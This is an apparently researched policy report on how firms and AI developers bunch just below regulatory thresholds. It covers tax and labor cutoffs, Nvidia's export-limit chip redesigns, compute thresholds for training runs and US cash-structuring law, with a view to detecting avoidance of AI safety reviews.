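Spain's Large Taxpayers' Unit is a closer parallel to an AI safety review, because its threshold determines how closely officials examine a firm. The unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and more demands for information, according to *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2012). A later version of that study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement* (Almunia and López-Rodríguez), used financial statements from nearly all Spanish firms between 1999 and 2007.

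In the published version of *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) concluded that firms bunched below the threshold to avoid the stricter enforcement. In an earlier draft, they calculated that the marginal firm, the one that moved furthest, cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5 percent, or almost half a million euros for a firm at this threshold. The prospect of closer scrutiny can therefore produce a measurable response, even though an inspection is not itself a tax.

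The same draft found that firms' revenue growth slowed substantially as they approached €6 million from below. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* explains that standard bunching estimates treat repeated observations of the same firms as separate cases. A cluster in such data could partly consist of firms that had always been that size. A slowdown near the threshold, by contrast, is evidence that firms were holding back. At an AI laboratory, the comparable evidence would be a team whose runs doubled in size each quarter until they reached 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and then stopped growing.

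Firms can also report less revenue without selling less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found suggestive evidence that firms below the threshold misreported their spending on materials and labor to evade taxes. The firms bunched just under €6 million may therefore include some that sold less and others that only reported less. A log that relied on teams' own figures would have the same problem. A team that trains on less data and a team that understates its computation would both add a run to the bin below the cutoff, but only the first would have used less computation. Reviewers could tell them apart by comparing the reported figures with independent records of chip use.

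Spanish firms were more inclined to avoid the unit in sectors where transactions left more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez interpret this as a sign that monitoring and traceable information reinforce each other, because inspectors can achieve more when they have records to check, which gives firms more reason to avoid inspection. If AI teams behaved similarly, giving reviewers detailed chip logs would make the review more effective and might also increase bunching below its cutoff. The amount of bunching is therefore a poor measure of how well a review works, because a review that never found anything would give teams little reason to avoid it.

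### Thresholds that bring duties

In France, many labor laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. An employer with 49 can avoid them by not hiring another worker, or might split the business into two companies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws cost employers the equivalent of a 2.3 percent variable tax on labor. For a firm with annual labor costs of €2 million, that would be €46,000 a year.

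Garicano and colleagues based their counterfactual on an economic model instead of a polynomial. In the model, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1978, more capable managers run larger firms. They added the French regulations to it, estimated its main parameters from the data, and calculated what firm sizes, productivity and welfare would be under different rules.

The approach can capture effects far from the threshold. A French firm with 500 employees cannot realistically shrink to 49, but the regulations still raise its labor costs, so it may hire fewer people. The standard bunching method would miss this because it assumes that firms respond only near the threshold and treats the counts further up as unaffected. In an AI laboratory, a slow review could reduce the number of runs at every size above the cutoff. A curve fitted to those reduced counts would then understate how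 many large runs teams would have planned without a review.

The French study also shows that bunching can reduce output even when nobody does anything wrong, because an efficient firm that stays at 49 employees produces less than it could. A laboratory has a similar loss if a team shrinks an experiment so much that it no longer answers the question. The 2.3 percent figure can't be applied to AI reviews, however, because it depends on French wages, French labor law and the assumptions of the model.

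### Round numbers and measurement error

Many thresholds are round numbers, and people often choose round numbers for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in exact thousands of rupees, and the largest cluster away from a tax threshold was at 250,000 rupees. Kleven and Waseem attribute the habit mainly to poor record keeping. To account for it, they separately analyzed people who had not reported round figures. For the full sample, they estimated how many people would choose a similarly round number that was not a threshold.

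The invented laboratory faces the same difficulty because its cutoff is a power of ten. A team may plan a run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP because the number is convenient, and the rule exempts a run of that size. Suppose the laboratory checks the bins that end at other round sizes where no rule applies, such as 10²³ FLOP, and finds about five more runs than expected in each. It should subtract five from the excess of 14. The remaining nine runs imply an average response of 0.045 log units, so the average team would shrink a run planned up to 11 percent above the cutoff, not 17 percent.

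Errors in counting computation can blur the pile or create a false one. The engineer in the earlier example, who assumed 33 percent of rated speed instead of 40, recorded a run as 0.08 log units smaller than it was, almost a full bin. If teams overestimate as often as they underestimate, the errors spread the pile across neighboring bins. If everyone uses the same low estimate, the whole distribution shifts down and no pile forms. But if teams use the low estimate only when it brings them under the cutoff, the log will contain the same excess and missing mass as if they had trimmed their runs.

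### The identification critique

Nobody can observe what the distribution inside the excluded window would have been without the threshold. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if people's preferences can follow any distribution, bunching at a kink or notch provides no information about the size of the taxable income elasticity. This elasticity is the percentage change in reported income when the share a person keeps of an additional dollar changes by 1 percent. Data on the entire distribution of incomes do not reveal it either.

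A pile just below a threshold can contain a few people who responded strongly or many who needed only a small change to get there. In the invented log, the 14 extra runs imply a response of 0.07 log units if the density just above the cutoff would otherwise have been 200 runs per log unit. If teams' plans had been crowded just above the cutoff, at a density of 400, the same 14 runs would imply a response of only 0.035 log units, or 8 percent. The implied cost of review in the notch model would then fall from 1.2 percent of the computing bill to about 0.3 percent.

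Researchers avoid this ambiguity by assuming a shape for the distribution. Blomquist and colleagues note in an earlier manuscript that Saez assumed a linear density across the kink, while Chetty and colleagues assumed a polynomial. If the assumed shape is correct, bunching identifies the elasticity. Weaker assumptions give a range of possible values, and Blomquist and colleagues found a wide range in their own example.

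Economists disagree about how far the problem extends to notches. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, 2021) reports that a notch, unlike a kink, identifies the elasticity even with a fully flexible distribution. The gap above a notch may explain why. In the simple notch model, if all teams face the same costs, the upper edge of the gap reveals the cost of review regardless of how many runs would have fallen inside it. In practice, teams' costs differ and frictions leave some runs in the gap, so its edge is hard to find. The paper also revisits the original application of the bunching estimator and finds that weaker assumptions produce meaningfully different results.

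The critique concerns estimates of how strongly people respond, but an incorrect counterfactual can also create an apparent pile when nobody is avoiding review. Suppose the laboratory assigns chips in standard blocks, and a full block produces slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Perhaps 30 runs would then have fallen in the bin below the cutoff even if there were no review, leaving an excess of only four. The laboratory could not detect this from a straight line fitted to the outer bins. It would have to check its chip assignments or see what happened after it moved the cutoff.

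Moving the cutoff helps show that the rule caused the pile, but it is less useful for measuring how much teams responded. If 14 extra runs appear below each new cutoff and disappear from below the old one, the chip blocks are an unlikely explanation. The laboratory would still need an assumption about the density of runs above the cutoff to estimate how far teams had reduced their runs.

### Splitting and relabeling in the same data

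The estimator is suited to trimming but can easily miss a split run. In the earlier example, each half of the split run uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP and falls in the bin from 23.7 to 23.8, outside the excluded window. The halves add nothing to the excess just below the cutoff, and they raise the laboratory's counterfactual curve. If many teams split their runs this way, the missing mass above the cutoff will be larger than the excess below it.

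Relabeling doesn't change a run's size, so it would produce no bunching in a log of all runs. The laboratory would have to count exploratory and production runs separately and look for a jump in the exploratory share just above the cutoff. If a run's category depends on a number, the laboratory can look for bunching around that number. Pakistan, for example, taxed people at the higher self-employed rates once self-employment made up more than half of their income. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below the 50 percent line and fewer just above it, which they interpret as evidence that taxpayers shifted income between the two categories.

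### Why a pile cannot convict one team

According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the method aims to estimate the fraction of people who moved from one side of a threshold to the other. The method does not identify who moved. Of the 34 runs just below the invented laboratory's cutoff, about 20 would have been there anyway. A reviewer who picked one of the 34 at random would have a 41 percent chance (14 in 34) of finding one that its team had shrunk, or 26 percent (9 in 34) after the correction for round numbers.

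Even when a case is in the pile because of the threshold, the person responsible for it may not have chosen to put it there. Danish workers with large tax deductions reached the top tax bracket at a higher wage than most of their colleagues. They still bunched at the wage where workers without deductions reached it, because employers and unions had set pay to suit the majority. Similarly, a laboratory's engineers might write a standard job template with a limit of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Every team that used the template would then add a run to the pile, even if it had never heard of the review.

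Reviewers can still use the pile of runs just below the cutoff to decide where to look. A sample from that bin should contain far more trimmed runs than a sample from elsewhere in the log. To learn why a team chose a particular run's size, reviewers would need evidence about that run, such as an earlier plan for a larger one or messages about the cutoff.

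## Whether AI developers and chip makers have bunched below cutoffs

Chip makers have designed AI chips to fall just below a government cutoff, and the evidence is public. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the export rules, uses numerical limits to decide which chips need a license. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded twice with versions for China that stayed under the limits. It sold the full-strength versions elsewhere, and would almost certainly have offered them in China without the rules. There is much less evidence that AI developers have sized training runs to stay below a cutoff.

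### Chips built to the export limits

The October 2022 rule required a license for a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 needed a license because its link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s and it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

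Because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that failed one of them. The A800 was an A100 with its link slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. In November 2022 Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. A slower link hampers large training runs because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

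BIS closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the link test and required a license for any chip with a processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), of 4,800 or more. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a license if their performance density was high enough, and a middle band of chips required at least advance notice to the government. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed neither if its performance density was below 3.2.

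Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below 2,400. Its area was about 814 square millimeters, so its density was 2.9.

| Rule | Limits | Full-strength chip | Version for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License if link is at least 600 GB/s and score at least 4,800 | A100: 600 GB/s, 4,992 | A800: 400 GB/s, 4,992 |
| October 2022 | Same | H100: 900 GB/s, about 15,800 | H800: 400 GB/s, about 15,800 |
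| October 2023 | No license or notice if TPP is below 2,400 and density below 3.2 | H100: TPP about 15,800, density 19 | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 |

The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. The notch model predicts a far smaller reduction for a training run, because a team planning one at almost seven times the cutoff would normally accept the review. But a chip maker that couldn't get a license would lose the whole sale, so it would have more reason to make a large reduction.

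### What the density limit achieved and missed

The density limit was a defense against splitting in hardware. With a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to combine to match one large chip. The density limit made this expensive. A chip with a TPP close to 2,400 needed at least 2,400 / 3.2 = 750 square millimeters of silicon to stay below the density limit, which is close to the largest area that manufacturers can print as a single piece. A buyer who wanted the processing performance of one H100 needed almost seven H20s, each about as large as the H100. But the density limit did not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600.

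Neither measure covered memory. The H20 could read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the standard H100's 3,350. Because BIS had dropped the link test, Nvidia could also restore the full 900 GB/s link. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. The H20 was therefore poor at pretraining but well suited to running finished models, and useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text during training.

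In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff, she would control the new chip the next day. The government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025. That requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 limits had covered.

### From the H20 to late 2026

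The government then relaxed its position. It allowed some H20 deliveries from August 2025 and small quantities of the more powerful H200 from February 2026, according to company statements reported in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In January 2026, BIS had begun considering licenses for the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on exports at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

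The January rule applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the cutoff, but AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the cutoff existed. Officials can set a cutoff just above an existing product, and only the order of events distinguishes this from avoidance. The A800 and the H20, by contrast, both came after the rules they complied with.

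Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

Limits on each chip also did not stop companies from renting chips abroad. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule that it said should prevent companies from circumventing the restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a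 data center that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centers count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers could respond to this new notch by offering Chinese customers slightly less than the limit, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, too recently to show whether they will.

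Smuggled chips, by contrast, usually exceed the limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, compares trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If so, chips were being smuggled while others were legally redesigned to meet the limits, and counting only the redesigned chips would miss much of the computing power that reached China.

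### Models near the legal thresholds

Do AI models cluster below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nvidia's chips did below the export limits? In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Of the 25 for which it gave figures, two were above 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York: Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, and xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

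Epoch's list doesn't have the gap just above 10²⁵ that bunching would leave. Six of the 25 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵: two for Inflection models and one each for models from Aramco, Zhipu, Mistral and Huawei. The next estimate is 1.6 × 10²⁵. Because the list starts at the threshold, it can't show whether models also clustered just below it.

Known models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold include the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 6.3 × 10²⁴, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ and Meta's video generator Movie Gen at slightly under 10²⁵. Meta, at least, was probably not trying to avoid the threshold, because it also trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold, and published enough detail for outsiders to calculate the figure.

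The timing also makes this list a weak test of whether developers responded to the cutoff. The EU's duties for such models began in August 2025, after Epoch had found nearly all of these models, and several of the runs took place before the Act became law. The list is more useful as a baseline. If models just above 10²⁵ are scarcer among releases from 2026 onward than among earlier ones, that change will be better evidence that developers responded than either distribution alone.

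Any bunching would probably come from developers whose largest model is near the cutoff. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have models well above 10²⁵ FLOP, so they must set up the required testing and reporting anyway, and one more model adds relatively little to the burden. A smaller company about to train its first model at that scale would take on the whole burden at once.

### Forecasts and later counts

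Two groups forecast in spring 2025 how many models would pass the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a median and a 90 percent range for the cumulative totals:

| Threshold | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |

One forecast put between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. It took its 10²⁶ threshold from the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). California and New York use the same number.

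Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2026, and about 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, its estimates ranged from 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. A model counts as notable if it set a record, was widely used or cited, was expensive to train, or was historically important.

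Epoch's mid-2025 count allows only a partial check of Kumar and Manning's ranges for the end of that year. Epoch counted 33 models above 10²⁵, already more than the bottom of the range for that threshold, and two above 10²⁶, one short of the bottom of the range with half the year left. It also named 22 models that it thought were probably below 10²⁵ but could not rule out, so the true total above that threshold may have been as high as 55 even among the models it examined.

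Checking the 2026 figures is harder because developers disclose so little. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in the same summary that training computation grows roughly fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest run would have grown about sixfold since Grok 4's release. Growth may have slowed, the summary may be out of date, or larger runs may have taken place without anyone publishing their size.

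A shortfall against either forecast would not be evidence of avoidance. Trimming compute near the cutoff would probably affect only a handful of models, while slower investment could easily account for a difference of a dozen. Kumar and Manning's range for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 is also 68 models wide.

### Why public estimates hide a small response

Most developers do not publish their training computation, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* labels estimates by confidence. With 90 percent probability, the true figure should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which it classes as speculative, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 90 percent range runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and includes both legal thresholds.

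When a developer discloses too little about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch estimates the computation from test scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose computation Epoch already knew. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 2.0 × 10²⁵, but both were actually below the European threshold.

Individual judgments about a model's computation can also move it across the cutoff. Inflection said its 2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's computation, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ because it assumed that the model had used at least as much as its weaker predecessor. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves a researcher looking for bunching with one fewer model below the cutoff and one more above it.

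Suppose an outsider estimated the sizes of the runs in the invented laboratory's log, and about two-thirds of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the truth. A factor of two is 0.3 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, more than four times the average response of 0.07 in that log. If the errors were normally distributed, they would spread the excess of 14 runs below the cutoff and the shortfall of 14 above it over so many bins that the two would nearly cancel. The expected excess in the bin just below the cutoff would fall from 14 runs to about 0.2, and no bin would be expected to differ from the smooth curve by more than about half a run.

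Even with perfect compute figures, there are too few models to detect bunching reliably. Six models lie just above 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is the normal number for a bin 0.1 log units wide, a response of 0.07 log units would move about four models below the cutoff, and the bin there would hold ten instead of six. Chance alone would produce ten or more about one time in twelve, even if every model were independent of the others.

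Public databases are also selective. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its definition of notable. A database that covers large models better than small ones will show too few models just below a cutoff, which could hide bunching there. Unreleased models don't appear. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so its count doesn't show how many jobs went into a model or whether a team split them to avoid a rule.

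A developer's own logs would not have these problems. They cover hundreds or thousands of runs, including abandoned ones, and record the chips and time each used. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows how detailed such records can be. For one stage of training, it lists 16 chips running for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of a rated speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An auditor with records like these for a whole company could test properly for bunching.

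### Other reasons for a smaller run

Even a reliable record of a smaller training run would not show why the developer made it smaller. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In September 2025 Epoch published an explanation unrelated to regulation. OpenAI had found that additional post-training improved a model more than the same amount of additional pretraining. Extending post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and preparation than competition allowed, so OpenAI applied as much of it as it could to a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation again.

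The gains from this approach were large enough to make the explanation plausible. In a joint article, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra reasoning training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o, although o1 also spent longer on each answer.

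The location of the thresholds is also evidence against an avoidance motive. Epoch estimated in mid-2025 that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-4.5 was already below the Californian threshold, and GPT-5 would have had to use less than a sixth as much compute to fall below the European one. Such estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter, but the reduction does not obviously exempt OpenAI from any legal duty.

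Developers also make smaller models because they are cheaper and faster to run. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Meta trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 this way. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. A company that expects millions of users has good reason to make smaller models whether or not a threshold exists.

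A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimated to be above that line, came out the following month. But xAI had done most of the work, at almost five times the threshold, while the order was still in force, since Elon Musk announced in early January that pretraining was complete. The release date therefore doesn't show that developers had been holding back because of the order.

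The documented cases of avoidance in the AI industry therefore come from chip makers. Epoch's lists and the *Thomson* report identify no developer that chose the size of a training run to escape a rule. The *Thomson* report compares its largest model with the European threshold, but that model used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the limit, so trimming is unlikely to explain its size. These sources are only weak evidence that no developer has done this, because none of them covers developers' motives. A developer that trims a training run also need not disclose that it had planned a larger one, whereas Nvidia had to publish the A800's specifications to sell it.

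## How finance, procurement and hazard rules deal with splitting

People split payments, companies and contracts to stay under legal limits long before anyone set a limit on training runs. Lawmakers have responded with aggregation rules, which count the parts together, and with penalties for splitting something to escape a limit. American law on cash transactions uses both, and its history shows the drawbacks of each.

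### Cash reports in the United States

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The reports help investigators trace money laundering and tax evasion. A report is not an accusation against the customer, and the bank does most of the paperwork.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Without this requirement, a customer could stay under the threshold by making two deposits of $6,000 on the same day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The examples below assume that each bank knows about every deposit at its own branches.

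| Cash deposits by one customer | Is a report due? |
|---|---|
| $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch that afternoon | Yes |
| $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes, because weekend deposits count as Monday's |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday | No |
| $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at a different bank on the same day | No |

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to find out why a customer made two deposits, but the customer can easily avoid it by waiting a day or going to another bank.

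The rule leaves another gap because it applies only if the bank knows about the transactions. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, which met the condition. The regulations go further for casinos. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a casino is deemed to know what its employees learn from examining its books and logs, even if the cashier who took the money did not know it.

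Officials must also decide when to treat separate customers as one. FinCEN has ruled on a case in which one person owned three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and bank account, and regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. Common ownership alone does not require a bank to combine the businesses' transactions, but such payments suggest that the businesses do not operate independently. Two teams at an AI laboratory could raise the same question if they had separate budgets but trained the same model.

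### Suspicion and the structuring offense

Suspicious activity reports cover some of what same-day aggregation misses. A bank must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction or group of transactions involving at least $5,000 was designed to avoid a currency report. These reports depend on judgment, and banks have tended to file too many. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators told banks that a series of transactions near $10,000 does not require a report unless the bank also has some reason to suspect evasion. According to FinCEN's announcement, the Treasury wanted to direct banks' effort away from "low-value activity" and toward more serious threats.

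The other rule makes the splitting itself a crime. Congress created this offense, called structuring, in 1986, after several appeals courts had held that splitting cash transactions was not criminal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction, or helping to structure one, "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

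The offense of structuring covers far more than the aggregation rule. According to FinCEN, it can involve any amount of cash, on one or more days, at one or more institutions. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report commits a crime, even though the deposits don't trigger a report. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it each evening commits no crime, although the bank statement looks the same. Establishing the offense therefore requires proof of purpose, while the aggregation rule applies mechanically.

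### What Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, a casino official told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check instead. A casino employee took him to nearby banks. He learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

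Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it, but he denied knowing that doing so was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew this, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court took the case because the criminal penalty at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the lower courts disagreed about what that required.

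In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the statute already required a purpose to evade the reporting requirement, so the word "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant something more.

Ginsburg rejected the government's argument that anyone who structures cash must have a bad purpose, writing that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious." A shop owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. Americans had also long divided payments lawfully. A stamp tax of 1862 charged two cents on checks of $20 or more, and in 1873 the Court said that a person who owed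 $20 could write two $10 checks and pay no tax. Taxpayers in Ratzlaf's time similarly gave a relative $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, because the gift tax exemption applied to each calendar year.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, rejected these comparisons. He argued that anyone convicted of structuring must have known that the government regulates large cash transactions and then tried to deprive it of information, so they could hardly claim to have had no warning. Blackmun also pointed out that nine other federal appeals courts had read the law as the trial judge did. He feared that the new requirement would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

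In the short term, Blackmun was largely right. Investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, because most courts had not required it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted by juries filed large numbers of petitions. Congress responded within the year by removing the willfulness requirement from the structuring offense, effective 23 September 1994. Prosecutors again needed to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

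The dispute involves distinguishing three things a person who splits a transaction might know or intend. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory bans splitting runs to avoid review, and a team splits a 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in two.

| What the laboratory must prove | Where American cash law uses this standard |
|---|---|
| The parts belong together and exceed the limit | Same-day aggregation, if the bank knows of the parts |
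| The team knew about the review and divided the run to avoid it | Structuring since September 1994 |
| The team also knew that dividing the run was forbidden | Criminal structuring under *Ratzlaf* |

An engineer's message proposing two jobs "so we don't need sign-off" would meet the middle standard. To meet the last standard, the laboratory would also need evidence that the team knew about the ban, such as a signed policy or a warning in the job-scheduling software.

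### The cost of acting on a pattern

The 1994 change made structuring easier to prove, but the government also had a faster remedy than prosecution: civil forfeiture, which allows it to take property connected with an offense without convicting the owner. Investigators could seize a bank account after showing a judge only that there was probable cause to believe structuring had occurred. If the owner contested the seizure, the government had to show that a violation was more likely than not in order to keep the money.

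The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined how the IRS had used this power. For its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring between fiscal years 2012 and 2014. The auditors excluded five that did not fit their criteria and 23 in which they could not determine the source of the money. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91 percent, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than the alleged structuring. Even if all 23 undetermined cases had involved criminal money, the share would have been 84 percent.

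The IRS found tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each. Most of these owners were businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA reviewed warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases and counted what they contained:

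| Evidence in the documents | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 209 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 203 | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on the same day | 151 | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees | 93 | 40% |
| Some cash transactions above $10,000 | 68 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 6 | 3% |

The cases with transactions above $10,000 do not fit well with a consistent plan to avoid reports. In 87 cases, the bank had also filed currency reports because the customer's transactions in a single day totaled more than $10,000. Those customers may have been trying to avoid a report without understanding that banks add same-day transactions together, or may not have been thinking about reports at all.

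An owner can be guilty of structuring even if the money was lawfully earned. The auditors read records of 229 interviews, nearly all of which took place after the seizure. In 141 (62 percent), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some form and admitted to deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. In 39, the owner acknowledged wanting to hide the transactions from the government. The agents may have been right about the owners' purpose in many cases, but the pattern they looked for was much worse at finding the drug dealers and money launderers that the program was supposed to target.

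In 54 interviews, other owners gave ordinary explanations that could not be seen in the pattern, such as withdrawing cash to buy stock or having an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. In 43 of these cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Another 30 owners gave reasons such as avoiding bank fees or paperwork, or following advice from a friend or bank employee to stay under $10,000. Some of these reasons are weaker defenses, because a person who keeps deposits small to save paperwork may still be trying to prevent the report.

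Only one of the 252 owners with lawful funds took the case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute if the owner settled the forfeiture. State, local and other federal agencies that helped with a case also had a financial interest, because they could receive up to 80 percent of what it brought in. They had been allotted $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from 2012 to 2015.

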